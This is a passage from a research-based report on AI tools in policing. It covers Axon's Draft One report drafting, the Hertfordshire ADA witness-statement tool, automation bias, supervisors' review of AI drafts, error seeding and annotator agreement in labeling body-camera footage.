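The best evidence on whether Draft One saves time comes from the Manchester trial, which Adams and colleagues ran in 2024. One of them worked for the police department. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, and compared 755 reports. They timed each report from when the officer opened it in the records system to when the officer submitted it for review, so the time included writing the narrative, checking it, filling in the rest of the form and any interruptions.

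The researchers found no significant difference in the time officers took per report. In their main analysis, officers with the tool took about 30 minutes less, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated from their published figures, runs from about 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. A few very long reports caused much of this uncertainty. Of the 755 reports, 23 took four hours or more, perhaps because officers opened them on one shift and finished them on another.

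When the researchers left out the longest 5% of reports, the officers with Draft One took about three minutes longer. The interval runs from about four minutes saved to ten minutes lost, so a saving of ten minutes or more is unlikely. Unlike the main analysis, this check was not in the plan the researchers registered before the trial. But it is more informative, because the main analysis alone could have missed even a large saving.

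In the same paper, the researchers also used 6,084 reports from a full year to compare how each group's writing times changed after the tool arrived. They again found no significant effect.

They offer two likely explanations. First, many officers already used templates for common incidents, so the AI replaced text that took little time to write. Second, the narrative is only part of a report. Officers also have to make a separate entry for every victim, witness, suspect and item of property, and Draft One made none of these entries.

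The trial took place in one medium-sized department with officers who were new to the tool, and developers have since had more than two years to improve Axon's software and the models behind it. A similar trial today might well find that the tool saves time. But better drafting would help only with the narrative, and officers would still have to check it.

The officers' own impressions were more positive. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of officers and supervisors after the trial. Of the officers who had used Draft One, 48% said it saved them time, but users and non-users did not differ significantly in their views of its speed and usefulness. Supervisors believed that reports had become better, more complete and quicker to write. The ACLU of Oregon, however, reads another study as showing that experienced police managers consider AI reports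 less accurate and less useful than human ones.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. The deputy chief had hoped for significant time savings but didn't find them, because reviewing drafts cut into the time officers saved on writing. Officers also had to add anything they had seen but not mentioned aloud, according to the deputy chief's remarks quoted by EFF.

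### The savings that users report

Other departments report large savings. In its launch statement, Axon quotes a Fort Collins sergeant who said the time his agency spent writing reports had fallen by 82%. Axon also says agency trials saved about an hour of paperwork a day. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, thinks Draft One could free up 25% of an officer's time, according to Techdirt.

In Fort Collins, reports written with Draft One took eight minutes on average and other reports took 23, according to the California public broadcaster KQED. That 65% saving is substantial but lower than the sergeant's 82%. The comparison also wasn't randomized. Murphy and O'Brien report that the tool worked badly in the city's noisy bar district, so officers may have used it mostly on calmer incidents, which take less time to write up anyway.

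Most of the other figures come from asking users. Officers in Campbell, California, said Draft One had saved them about 50 hours in its first month, KQED reports. In Heber City, Utah, an officer told reporters that the rival product Code Four saved him six to eight hours a week, according to Sims. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu* reports that in July 2026 Axon claimed a total saving of about 300,000 hours on 600,000 reports, based on customer surveys. That is half an hour per report, twice the difference Fort Collins found.

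The Manchester results are a good reason to distrust such estimates. Nearly half of the officers with the tool believed they had saved time, but the records system showed no overall saving. Officers may notice that a draft appears in seconds and forget the many small corrections afterwards. The tool may also make the work less tiring without making it shorter. That would be a benefit, but it wouldn't let a chief put more officers on patrol.

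Axon reports that in its own double-blind study, Draft One's narratives matched or beat officers' own on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. But the Australian draft could have scored well on most of these measures, since a false statement about threats can be neutral and coherent. Someone has to compare the narrative with the recording to check whether it is true.

### Witness statements in Hertfordshire

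Walley and Glasspoole-Bird's March 2025 evaluation covers ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements after video interviews. The police force using it holds these interviews for domestic abuse cases that aren't urgent. ADA produces a draft two or three minutes after the interview. The officer corrects it, and the witness reads and signs it.

A witness statement is harder for a language model to write than an officer's report, because the statement must represent the witness's own words, including any swearing. ADA at first replaced swear words with asterisks. One officer noticed that ADA had used "insidious", a word the witness had not said. The meaning may have been about right, but witnesses can lose credibility in court if they speak very differently from their statements.

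The evaluation covers only the first version of ADA, and the samples were small. The force had paused the project, so the evaluators worked with test interviews and a few closed cases. For the closed cases, they could compare ADA's statement with one that an officer had already written from the same interview. They published these extracts in disguised form:

| Detail | ADA's statement | The officer's statement |
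|---|---|---|
| Date of the assault | "a Sunday morning" | Sunday, February 18, 2024 |
| What led to it | The witness had locked their phone | The witness refused to give the man more money, and he then tried to take the phone |
| The assault | He tried to strangle the witness, then stopped of his own accord | He pinned the witness down with his hands around the neck for a few seconds, but didn't squeeze |
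| The emergency call | He took the phone from the witness's hand and disconnected the call | He knocked the phone out of the witness's hand |

The seemingly small difference in how the two statements describe the emergency call would matter to a prosecutor. A man who takes a phone and disconnects the call has deliberately stopped someone from getting help, but knocking the phone away could have been deliberate or could have happened in a struggle. The evaluators compared the statements with each other and not with the call, so they can't tell which is correct, and the officer's version could be the wrong one.

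The evaluators estimated that an officer might need to rework half of ADA's text in this example. They also asked whether an officer under time pressure would check how the witness lost the phone. Both sentences read naturally, so only an officer who remembered the exact words or replayed the call would have a reason to change one.

ADA also invented details. Some were easy to catch, such as the name of an Indian politician, "Akhilesh Yadav", which appeared at random. Others looked like ordinary parts of a statement. The error log includes a woman "of average height and brown hair" whom nobody had described, a threat at about 18:00 when the witness had given no time, and clear weather with nothing blocking the witness's view. Statements often contain a description, a time and the viewing conditions, so the model may have added these details because they are common. If it was raining that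 day, a defense lawyer could use the error about the weather to attack the rest of the statement.

The developers fixed the early errors quickly, but some of the fixes caused new ones. Officers also found that ADA included every person and place that came up in the call, even a new partner who had nothing to do with the offense. It presented events out of order, and in complicated cases it sometimes left out facts that the prosecution would need to prove the offense.

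The evaluators then compared 14 AI statements with eight written by officers. The officers made more than twice as many grammatical errors, but their statements were easier to read and more conversational. The AI statements were more uniform and more academic. ADA could therefore improve a force's worst statements while making its best ones worse.

The force's own data showed that work took longer with ADA, although most of the officers who had used it said it sped up their work. In cases that led to an investigation, the video call took six minutes longer and the paperwork took 48 minutes longer. Across all types of calls, the evaluators estimated about 18.5 extra minutes per incident, or roughly an hour per shift for the busiest officers. They warn that there were too few ADA cases for firm conclusions. Officers were still learning the tool, and they may have used the extra time on calls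 to ask better questions.

Checking also spread to people who weren't supposed to do it. Some interviewees described an extra check, not shown on the force's official process map, after an officer had assembled the case file. The evaluators feared that other officers would have to go through the statements thoroughly at this stage to stop errors from reaching prosecutors. An extra check may well be sensible, but unless it is planned, nobody will account for the time it takes or decide who is responsible for it.

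The witness also checks the statement, which doesn't happen with an ordinary police report. One officer argued that a misrepresentation should never survive, because both the officer and the witness read the statement in full. But a person who has just described being abused may not want to go back over it all closely, or may assume that the police know how a statement should sound. Officers also often ended the call before the statement was ready, although the original plan was to keep the witness on the call until the statement was signed.

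ADA also had benefits. An officer with dyslexia said typing notes had always taken a lot of attention away from the witness. With ADA, this officer could listen properly and build more rapport, and reported "huge" time savings. Another officer took less than one page of notes instead of the usual three to four. Officers said they made more eye contact, asked witnesses to repeat themselves less often and had more time to think about the next question. One used the time to look up earlier incidents and ask about them.

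One of their colleagues was skeptical and said witness engagement had not been a problem before. The evaluators didn't interview any witnesses, so the claim that witnesses felt more listened to comes only from the police. The benefit for the dyslexic officer is more convincing, because that officer could compare working with and without the tool. A force could offer ADA to officers who struggle with writing and let the others continue as before.

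An officer who writes the statement during the interview notices gaps while the witness is still there to fill them. Officers can miss these gaps when the software takes the notes, because ADA produces nothing until the interview is over. One officer feared that ADA would make people lazy and weaken their questioning, because they would lose the "to and fro" between writing and asking.

Officers asked for a new screen in the second version, where they could check the people, places and times before ADA wrote anything. Checking at that point seems better than checking the finished statement, because a wrong time is easier to notice in a short list than in a page of fluent prose, and correcting it there keeps it out of every document ADA produces.

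### Recording the officer's memory first

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects to the order of these steps. It argues that officers should record their memories "before they are contaminated" by an AI's account of the recording, according to Engadget. Elvin Barren, the police chief in Southfield, Michigan, told WXYZ that he wants officers to own their reports and to be able to explain what happened from their own recollection.

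When an officer writes a report from memory, it gives a court a second source, and the report and the video support each other if they match. A match means very little if the officer started from a draft that software made from the audio, because the report then came from the recording. Reading the draft can also change what the officer remembers, much as reading a transcript changes what people hear in unclear audio. Afterwards, even an honest officer may not be able to distinguish their own memory from the draft.

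The wording of the sign-off hides the draft's possible influence on the officer's memory. In Gilbert, the officer declared the report to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events", according to ABC15. But the officer signed after reading and editing the text Draft One produced, so part of that recollection may have come from the draft.

A draft can also help a dishonest officer by showing what the microphone missed. If an officer shoved someone and nobody spoke, the officer can see that the draft doesn't mention the shove and leave it out of the report. Omitting it is riskier if the officer has to write an account before seeing the draft, without knowing what the draft will contain.

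The ACLU also values the act of writing, because officers who have to justify a stop or search in their own words must think about whether they had good grounds. If the software writes the justification, an officer can skip that thinking.

Supporters of the tools reply that unaided memory isn't reliable either. Officers may write a report hours after an incident, with several other calls in between. People remember the gist of a conversation much better than its exact words. The Fort Collins sergeant said that Draft One included statements and actions that officers could easily have overlooked when writing by hand. Adams and colleagues add that poor spelling, grammar and tone have long been a problem in police reports, and that AI could help.

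This reply is strong for anything said aloud, because a recording is a much better source than memory for the exact words of a threat or a confession. But it is weak for what the officer saw and thought, because the recording doesn't contain the officer's reasons for drawing a gun. A good procedure would therefore take quotations from the recording and have the officer describe from memory what they saw and thought.

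For example, the officer could dictate a short account of what they saw, did and concluded, and save it before the software shows a draft. The officer would then use the draft to correct quotations and add forgotten details, marking any point where the draft changed their mind. The spoken summaries from the Manchester training come close to this if officers record them before seeing any draft.

Having officers write down what they remember before they read the AI draft would not satisfy the ACLU, which opposes AI-drafted police reports altogether. The ACLU of Oregon considers the contamination of memory unsolvable even in theory. A note written beforehand preserves what the officer remembered, so a court can compare it with later testimony, but it can't protect the officer's memory from the draft.

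Writing the note would take perhaps five minutes, which is a lot for a tool whose main purpose is to save time. A department could limit the rule to arrests, searches and uses of force, where the officer's perceptions matter most, and let officers start from the draft for minor reports, such as a stolen bicycle.

Some other products start with the officer's account. The Federation of American Scientists describes systems where officers type the relevant facts, and others that interview them aloud. Truleo has offered a version that turns an officer's voicemail into a report, according to Walley and Glasspoole-Bird. These designs avoid showing the officer a story made from the recording, but a question such as "Did he resist?" can also suggest an answer. The model can still add facts while rewriting what the officer said, so the officer's original words have to stay in the file, separate from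 the finished report, for someone to check what the software changed.

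## How often reviewers catch the machine's errors

No one seems to have published a count of the errors that officers and sergeants miss in AI-drafted reports. That would require comparing the drafts, the signed reports and the recordings line by line. Existing experiments each cover one part of the problem. They are a fair guide to which errors reviewers are likely to miss, but a much poorer guide to how many.

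### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice even though available evidence contradicts it, as when an officer leaves an invented threat in a draft. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine didn't point it out, as when an officer who drew a gun reads and signs a draft that doesn't mention it.

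The classic experiment comes from aviation psychology. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had volunteers watch the instruments in a simulated flight task and respond to events. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the volunteers were 80 students. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. When it failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while those with only the instruments responded to 97% of the same events. Both groups could see the instruments, so many students with the computer had apparently stopped checking them and were waiting for the computer. Students with the computer also made commission errors, following its recommendations when the instruments contradicted them.

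A related report, *Automation*, attributes the omission errors to the aid rather than to a general tendency toward complacency, because people without the aid handled the same events well. But the aid modestly improved performance on the events where it worked, so its value depends on how often it fails. If people respond to 97% of events without the aid, but with it respond to all the events it announces and 59% of those it misses, they gain 3 points on the first group and lose 38 on the second. The aid then does more harm than good once it misses more than about one event in 14. Officers who write by hand surely leave out more than 3% of what matters, which gives drafting software more room to help.

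Other simulator studies from the same research program found both kinds of error among professional pilots. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. Those who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but imposing accountability from outside made no significant difference. That is discouraging for the sign-off, which imposes accountability in the same way.

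None of these results measure how often officers catch errors in police reports. The police task is harder in one respect, because an officer may have to search an hour of video for the correct information, while the students in the simulator could read it from a nearby dial. But officers were at the scene and have careers at stake, which may make them more likely to catch errors than the student volunteers were. The 59% figure mostly shows how much less attention people can pay to a source even when it is easy to check.

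The students also had little time to get used to the computer, so the experiment can't show how scrutiny fades after dozens of good drafts. In Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief in Fairfax County, Virginia, compares that complacency to that of drivers who follow their navigation app the wrong way even though they suspect the mistake.

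### Ninety-two supervisors reading blind

Ian Adams, who led the Manchester trial of Draft One, has also tested the supervisors who review reports after officers do. In a 2026 experiment, he and other researchers recruited 92 reviewers, all sergeants or above, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. They made 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomized trial, or about 4.4 ratings per report. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports, according to the ACLU. The experiment was triple-blind, which usually means that the participants, experimenters and analysts don't know which item is which.

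The reviewers could not tell which reports involved AI, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They found no reliable difference in overall quality, but they rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). Adams told the ACLU that the effect would move a report from roughly the 50th percentile to the 36th for perceived accuracy.

This accuracy result deserves some caution. The researchers tested six aspects of quality, and six independent tests have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one result below the usual 0.05 threshold by luck. They point out that all six estimates were lower for the AI-assisted reports (p = 0.031, the chance of six tossed coins all landing the same way up). But the same people scored all six aspects of the same reports, and a reviewer who disliked a report probably marked it down on several of them. The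 six scores are therefore probably not independent, which makes this weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.031 would normally be.

The approval rates are more worrying than the ratings, because reviewers considered the AI-assisted reports less accurate but were no more likely to send them back. They approved about 22% of the reports in both groups, which matches earlier estimates of how often supervisors approve a report on the first attempt. Rubber-stamping doesn't explain the result, since these supervisors would have sent back nearly four reports in five. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference. If the readers were spread evenly, only about 90 of the ratings concerned AI-assisted reports, and the experiment could have missed a gap of ten percentage points.

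Still, the equal rates don't support the hope that supervisors will send back fewer reports if the writing is smoother. They also complicate the ACLU's view that AI reports don't fool experienced police managers. The managers did give lower marks, but their private doubts don't help a defendant if the report goes through anyway.

The experiment directly tested whether reviewers could recognize AI writing, but not whether they could find false statements. The reviewers judged only how accurate each report seemed to an experienced reader. A direct test of error detection would give them reports with known errors and count how many they found. These are different skills, since a supervisor could identify every AI-assisted report and still miss every mistake in them, while a sergeant could notice that a report has the wrong man holding the knife without knowing whether AI wrote it.

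A department can tell which reports its software drafted by having the software label them. Adams and the other researchers call for "structural substitutes" of this kind wherever a policy assumes that supervisors can recognize AI text. Labels won't reveal when an officer secretly pastes notes into a public chatbot, and the finding that detection was about as accurate as chance suggests that a sergeant won't notice either.

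Errors are harder to catch, partly because supervisors may be looking for the wrong things. The AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read, but the reviewers' ratings did not follow either of two objective measures of complexity. One was Flesch Reading Ease, which is based on word and sentence length, and the other scored letters roughly as in Scrabble. Difficult prose matters because jurors may have to read the reports. Reviewers also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which is unsurprising because the tool works only from a transcript, but approved them at the same rate as the other reports.

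Adams and the other researchers therefore want to retrain supervisors on what quality means. On Just Science, Adams, a former police officer, said many officers get into trouble under cross-examination over wrong or missing facts, but none do over a misspelled word. A May 2026 Police1 article gives a similar example of good practice, in which a sergeant sends back a grammatical report because it doesn't explain the officer's actions well enough for court. Such training should help supervisors catch visible gaps, such as a search with no stated reason, but it can't help a sergeant who has only the report notice that it records a suspect's "no" as "yes".

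### Axon's own blinded study

By contrast, the results of Axon's study, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, favored Draft One. Twenty-four outside experts scored 118 narratives from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones involved the software. Two experts read each narrative.

| | Adams | Axon |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 92 police supervisors | 24 experts in policing, criminal law, or equity and inclusion |
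| Reports | 80, including 20 written with Draft One | 118, including 59 written with Draft One |
| Where the reports came from | A randomized trial | Axon's customer data program, filtered by length and type of incident |
| Accuracy rated? | Yes | No |
| Overall quality | No reliable difference | 4.06 with Draft One, 3.93 without |
| Significant differences in ratings | Lower accuracy with AI | Better terminology and coherence with AI |

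The experts scored reports written with Draft One higher than those written without it on terminology (4.20 versus 3.97) and coherence (4.05 versus 3.75). The two groups scored about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The gains are modest but believable, because language models often write better English than tired officers do.

None of the five scales measured whether the narrative was true. The closest was completeness, which measured whether the narrative included the relevant facts, and a reader who hasn't seen the incident can only judge that by what such reports usually contain. Axon's summary credits the results partly to calibration that "ensures that the generated narratives remain factual and reliable," a claim the study can't support.

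Axon also drew the reports from agencies' ordinary use of the product instead of assigning officers to use it at random. Officers may have chosen Draft One for incidents that were easier to write up, or the officers who liked the tool may have been better or worse writers to begin with. Axon limited both groups to reports of similar length and incident type, which helps but can't remove such differences. The sample size is not entirely clear. Kulkarni and colleagues, who work for Axon, report the same scores and describe 113 pairs of reports, but with 59 narratives in each group, 113 is more likely to be the number of ratings.

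Axon also counted how often narratives described suspects with "very active" verbs such as "run", as opposed to "walk" or "sit". Draft One's narratives used fewer of them, which Axon considers fairer to people who are innocent until proven guilty. This may be fairer if officers tend to exaggerate, but a narrative that avoids "ran" is less accurate if the suspect did run. The only way to tell is to check the narratives against the footage.

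The two studies are compatible, since readers may well find AI-assisted reports better written and still rate them less accurate when asked. Readers who know that AI was involved can also like the result. In Kent County, Michigan, the undersheriff told WXYZ that prosecutors found AI reports more thorough than some that officers typed themselves. The prosecutors may be right, since a transcript preserves details that a busy officer forgets, but false details also make a report look thorough.

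### How a false report changes memory

Unlike the sergeant and Axon's experts, the officer was at the scene, but that advantage shrinks if reading the draft alters the officer's memory. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested this with 432 participants. Participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report about it that was either accurate or contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident.

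The false report significantly impaired participants' memory and changed how they perceived the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The researchers also tried two safeguards: active error monitoring, in which participants deliberately looked for mistakes in the report, and watching the body-camera footage.

In the journal article, the researchers call the safeguards "largely effective". *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, which they presented at a conference in May 2026, describes the protection as "partial". The two descriptions can both be true, but a police force should plan for partial protection.

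The participants were probably members of the public, since the researchers measured how strongly they identified with the police. They knew the incident only from reading about it. An officer who was there remembers faces, noises and the layout of the room, and may be less likely to be misled by a false report. But the officer may have dealt with several similar incidents on the same shift, and presumably identifies with the police more strongly than most people do. An experiment with officers who had attended a staged incident would provide stronger evidence.

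Active monitoring is the cheaper safeguard. It asks reviewers to find the mistakes in a draft, so they stop at each claim and ask where it came from. The usual instruction is just to review the draft, and someone reading only to see whether it is acceptable will mostly follow the story. A department could build active monitoring into the form by asking the officer to name the three facts most likely to be wrong and say what they checked each one against.

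Even a careful reader may remember a report less well than its writer. Adams asked listeners of Just Science to imagine a sergeant trying, a year after an incident, to recall a report they had written and another they had only read. Adams left patrol almost ten years ago and still gets calls from friends about old incidents that have been forgotten because somebody else wrote them up. This is an anecdote, but it fits what psychologists know about memory. Quinn's worst case is an officer who is asked about the report at a homicide trial a year later and answers, "I don't know, the AI wrote that, I signed it."

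### Officers who already agree with the machine

An experiment with Dutch police suggests that officers are selective about which machine recommendations they believe. In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each scenario, officers had to choose one of two locations to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them.

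The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location their experience would favor. For example, people who rob cash machines nearly always leave by highway in fast cars, so officers would expect to wait near the highway. The system sometimes recommended the location that officers would favor and sometimes the other one. It gave a short explanation only in some cases.

Officers trusted the advice more when it matched their professional judgment. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in unexplained advice at 5.26 when it matched and 4.73 when it didn't. With an explanation, the ratings were 5.25 and 4.98. Matching had a statistically significant effect on trust, but explaining the advice did not. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor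 information that supports what they already think, and less prone to automation bias than feared.

The first half of that conclusion is stronger than the second. Officers rated even advice that went against their judgment above the middle of the scale, so it is an exaggeration to say that they trusted only what confirmed their views. The researchers also left a group that received no AI advice out of their analysis, so we cannot tell how many officers would have chosen the same location anyway. And the officers were encountering the system for the first time. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias occurs mainly in fields that have long used highly reliable systems, and report drafting may become one of them.

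When reviewing a drafted report, an officer who believes a man was aggressive will probably notice if the draft calls him calm. If the draft turns an ambiguous remark into a threat, the same officer has less reason to question it, because it fits what they already believed. Officer review is therefore better at removing errors that contradict the officer's version of events than errors that support it, which are the errors a defendant most needs someone to catch.

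Vendors could easily add a button that explains why a sentence is in the draft, so the weak effect of explanations matters. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that a good explanation should help an officer decide whether to follow advice, reject it or cross-check it. For a police report, the most useful explanation is probably a link to the relevant seconds of audio, because it directs the officer to the evidence, whereas the officer might believe a fluent paragraph about the software's reasoning without checking it.

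### When a person and a machine do better together

Keeping a human in the loop often fails in its aim of getting better results than either the person or the AI would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

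Combining people and AI tended to reduce performance when the task was to make a decision, and worked better when the task was to create something. It also tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who know a task well can also tell when the AI is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they used much weaker AI than today's, and few resembled police work.

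Drafting a police report is creative work, but approving each sentence is a decision. An officer and an AI have the best chance of doing better together than either would alone if the department takes exact words from the recording and has the officer write what they saw and thought. Asking the officer to approve everything in one pass gives them a decision task, the kind on which human-AI combinations have done worst.

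### Two signatures on one text

Many departments have a sergeant approve the report after the officer has signed it, but this second check may add little. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that software drafts 1,000 reports and 50 of them contain a material error, meaning one that could affect a charge or a verdict. If the officers catch 60% of these errors, they catch 30 and miss 20. If the sergeants then catch 20% of the remaining errors, they catch 4, and 16 reports still contain a material error after both reviews.

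The sergeants might also have caught 60%, rather than 20%, if they had reviewed the same 50 faulty drafts before any officer edited them. That rate would carry over to the 20 errors the officers left only if the two checks were independent, meaning that an error the officer missed was no harder for the sergeant to find than any other. In that case, the sergeants would catch another 12 errors and leave 8.

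That assumption fails when the officer and the sergeant both read the same text. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are visible on the page, such as impossible dates or sentences that contradict each other. The other 20 read perfectly well, and finding them generally requires playing the recording. An officer who reads carefully but doesn't open the video will catch the first 30. A sergeant who reads just as carefully would look for those same 30, so nearly all the errors left are ones that careful reading doesn't reveal. The sergeant would need local knowledge or luck to catch even 4 of them.

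The second check can also weaken the first, because some officers will read a report less carefully if they know a sergeant will read it too. Suppose the officers' catch rate falls from 60% to 50%. They leave 25 of 50 errors, the sergeants catch a fifth of those, and 20 remain. Officers working alone at 60% would also have left 20, so the department is paying for a second review that doesn't reduce errors.

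Confirmation bias also skews the remaining errors toward the officer's version of events. Suppose half of the 50 errors favor that version and half go against it. If the officers catch 20 of the 25 that go against them and only 10 of the 25 that favor them, they still catch 60% overall, but 15 of the 20 errors they miss favor the police. A sergeant who shares the officer's outlook won't do much to correct this imbalance.

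The sergeant's check would catch more errors if it used a source other than the report. For each arrest, the sergeant could watch the minute or two of footage on which the case depends before reading the narrative. If that caught half of the 20 errors the officers had left, 10 would remain, instead of the 16 left when the sergeant only reads the report. The sergeant could then skip the rest of the report and still catch more errors than by reading all of it. Real catch rates are unknown and could be quite different, but a second reader with no new information will catch fewer errors than people would assume from the sergeant's signature.

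### What a planted error can measure

Nobody knows how often reviewers catch real errors, but having the software plant errors in drafts on purpose seems like a convenient way to measure this. Software engineers have long used a similar method, called error seeding, to estimate how many faults are left in a program. They plant known faults, see what share the testers find, and assume that the testers find the same share of the real ones.

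In the invented example, a department could plant 20 plausible errors, such as a wrong street or a swapped speaker. If the officers find 12 of them, their catch rate is 60%. They also found 30 real errors, so the estimated total of real errors is 30 divided by 0.6, or 50. That leaves about 20 still in the reports, which matches the true number in the example.

If the department instead plants 20 sentences about time loops, the officers will find all 20, for an apparent catch rate of 100%. Dividing the 30 real errors they found by 1 gives an estimated total of 30, so the department concludes that no errors are left, when there are still 20. The method works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and a sentence about a time loop is far easier to find than an invented threat in a domestic-abuse case.

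An absurd planted error also tests the wrong skill. An officer can spot it from general knowledge alone, but the software's most dangerous mistakes are plausible to anyone who doesn't know what happened in the incident. For the same reason, catching the frog error in Heber City is weak evidence that officers' review works.

Planted sentences also cannot test whether officers catch omissions, because they only require the officer to notice something that is in the draft. To test for omissions, the software would have to delete a true statement and check whether the officer puts it back.

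Absurd errors may still help by getting officers to read in search of mistakes, as participants did in the active-monitoring part of Spearing and colleagues' experiment. They could equally lead officers to miss other mistakes. Radiologists who find one abnormality on a scan are more likely to miss a second, and an officer who has found an absurd error might also stop looking. A department could test this by comparing reports with and without planted errors.

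A department could test reviewers without putting false information into real cases by planting plausible errors in copies of drafts from closed cases. A trainer would change a few facts and remove a few others, and officers would review the copies with the footage available and the normal time limit. Ideally the copies would be mixed in with real work, because officers who know they are being tested will check more carefully, but the software would then have to keep the copies out of case files. Twenty drafts per officer would give only a rough catch rate for each person, but together they would provide the department-wide rate that is now missing.

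## Labeling and sorting body-camera video

Most body-camera footage goes unwatched, and when software labels it, the labels determine which recordings a person sees. An officer who signs an AI-drafted report, by contrast, has at least received the draft. How much a department can rely on the labels depends on who labeled the examples used to train the software and how closely those people agreed.

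### How people and software make a label

The developers first choose categories and write definitions. Two annotators then watch and label each sample recording so that the developers can measure agreement. The developers set aside a minority of the labeled recordings for testing, then either train a model on the rest or put the definitions into a prompt for an existing model. The model then labels new footage, which the department can sort by label or by score.

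OpenBWC, a project of the Rochester police and two universities, follows these steps on a small scale. Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026) cut 15 videos into 783 ten-second windows for *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage*, and annotators labeled 428 of them. They gave each of these windows one label for setting (patrol vehicle, outdoors, indoors or low visibility) and one for movement (routine, high activity, foot pursuit or unknown). Annotators chose "low visibility" for about 19% of the windows. Without that option, they would have had to guess the setting, and the model would have learned from their guesses.

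The software turns a few frames from each window of video into numbers that describe the image, and it can also measure how the picture shifts from frame to frame. A simple model then learns which numbers go with which label. The best model for labeling settings was right 78.75% of the time, and the best for labeling movement was right 88.33% of the time.

The movement model is much less useful than its 88% accuracy suggests. About 81% of the labeled windows were routine, so a program that always answered "routine" would score about 81%. None of the models detected any foot pursuits, so a supervisor who used this software to look for chases would find none. The test also excluded the roughly 14% of labeled windows in which the setting or movement changed partway through, and those may include the moments when an officer starts to run.

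OpenBWC also analyzes audio. In 2025, Srbinovska and colleagues used a language model to search its transcripts for signs of respect and de-escalation. They added a step in which people verify and correct the automated transcripts, because these were too poor for critical incidents.

Annotators need their own tools to produce the examples. *CVAT-BWV* (Hejabi, Padte and colleagues, 2024) presents a free annotation program that a department can run on its own computers without sending footage elsewhere. The program automates tedious work by drafting a transcript, separating the speakers, drawing boxes around people and vehicles, and comparing faces to warn the annotator about boxing the same person twice. The annotator corrects the transcript, moves lines to the right speaker, links each voice to a person on screen and decides whether to dismiss the warning. Only the annotator answers the questions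 about what each person did.

An annotator may accept a wrong line in the machine transcript, just as an officer might, and the developers will then train the next model on that mistake as if it were correct.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators can agree on most videos overall but disagree on most of the videos that at least one of them marked as showing force. Suppose they watch the same 100 videos and each marks 10 as showing force. If only four of those videos are the same, each annotator has marked six that the other did not. They agree on 88 of the 100 videos, but on only four of the 16 that either of them marked.

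Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both annotators had labeled at random, each choosing "force" 10% of the time, they would have agreed on "force" in 1% of the videos and on "no force" in 81%, for a chance agreement of 82%. They actually agreed on 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.33 is rather poor. A vendor who reported only "88% agreement" would give the wrong impression, even though the figure is accurate.

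### From a face to an insult

Some labels leave annotators much more room to disagree than others:

| Label | What the annotator has to decide | What could settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A face to blur | Whether a face is visible | Looking at the frame again |
| A search | Whether an officer searched a person or place, and when the search began | A written definition, for example of whether patting a pocket counts |
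| Use of force | Whether contact amounted to force, and how serious it was | Department policy, if the camera captured enough |
| Disrespect | How the officer's words and tone come across | Often nothing, because people judge the same words differently |

*OmniEye* (2026), a paper on video software for police, compares two annotators who labeled the same windows of video and gave reasons. Even with the labels reduced to two options, they disagreed on 45% of the windows, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. When an annotator's reason was that nothing notable had happened, the disagreement rate was only 10%. It rose to 63% for interactions between an officer and a subject and 68% for searches, entries and room clearing, though the last figure rests on just 28 mentions. The overall pattern is plausible because people find it easier to agree that nothing notable happened than to agree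 on what matters in an interaction.

The annotators weren't necessarily careless. *OmniEye* also describes an informal session in which reviewers thinking about tactics saw nothing in common between two recordings, while others, thinking about procedure and liability, grouped them as traffic stops with drivers who at first refused to get out. Both views were reasonable, but a model trained on one would look wrong to people who held the other.

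A better definition of force won't help an annotator label it when the video shows only the front of someone's jacket. Srbinovska and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Willits and Makin, which found that most recordings of force were not clear enough in sound and picture for human coders to interpret reliably.

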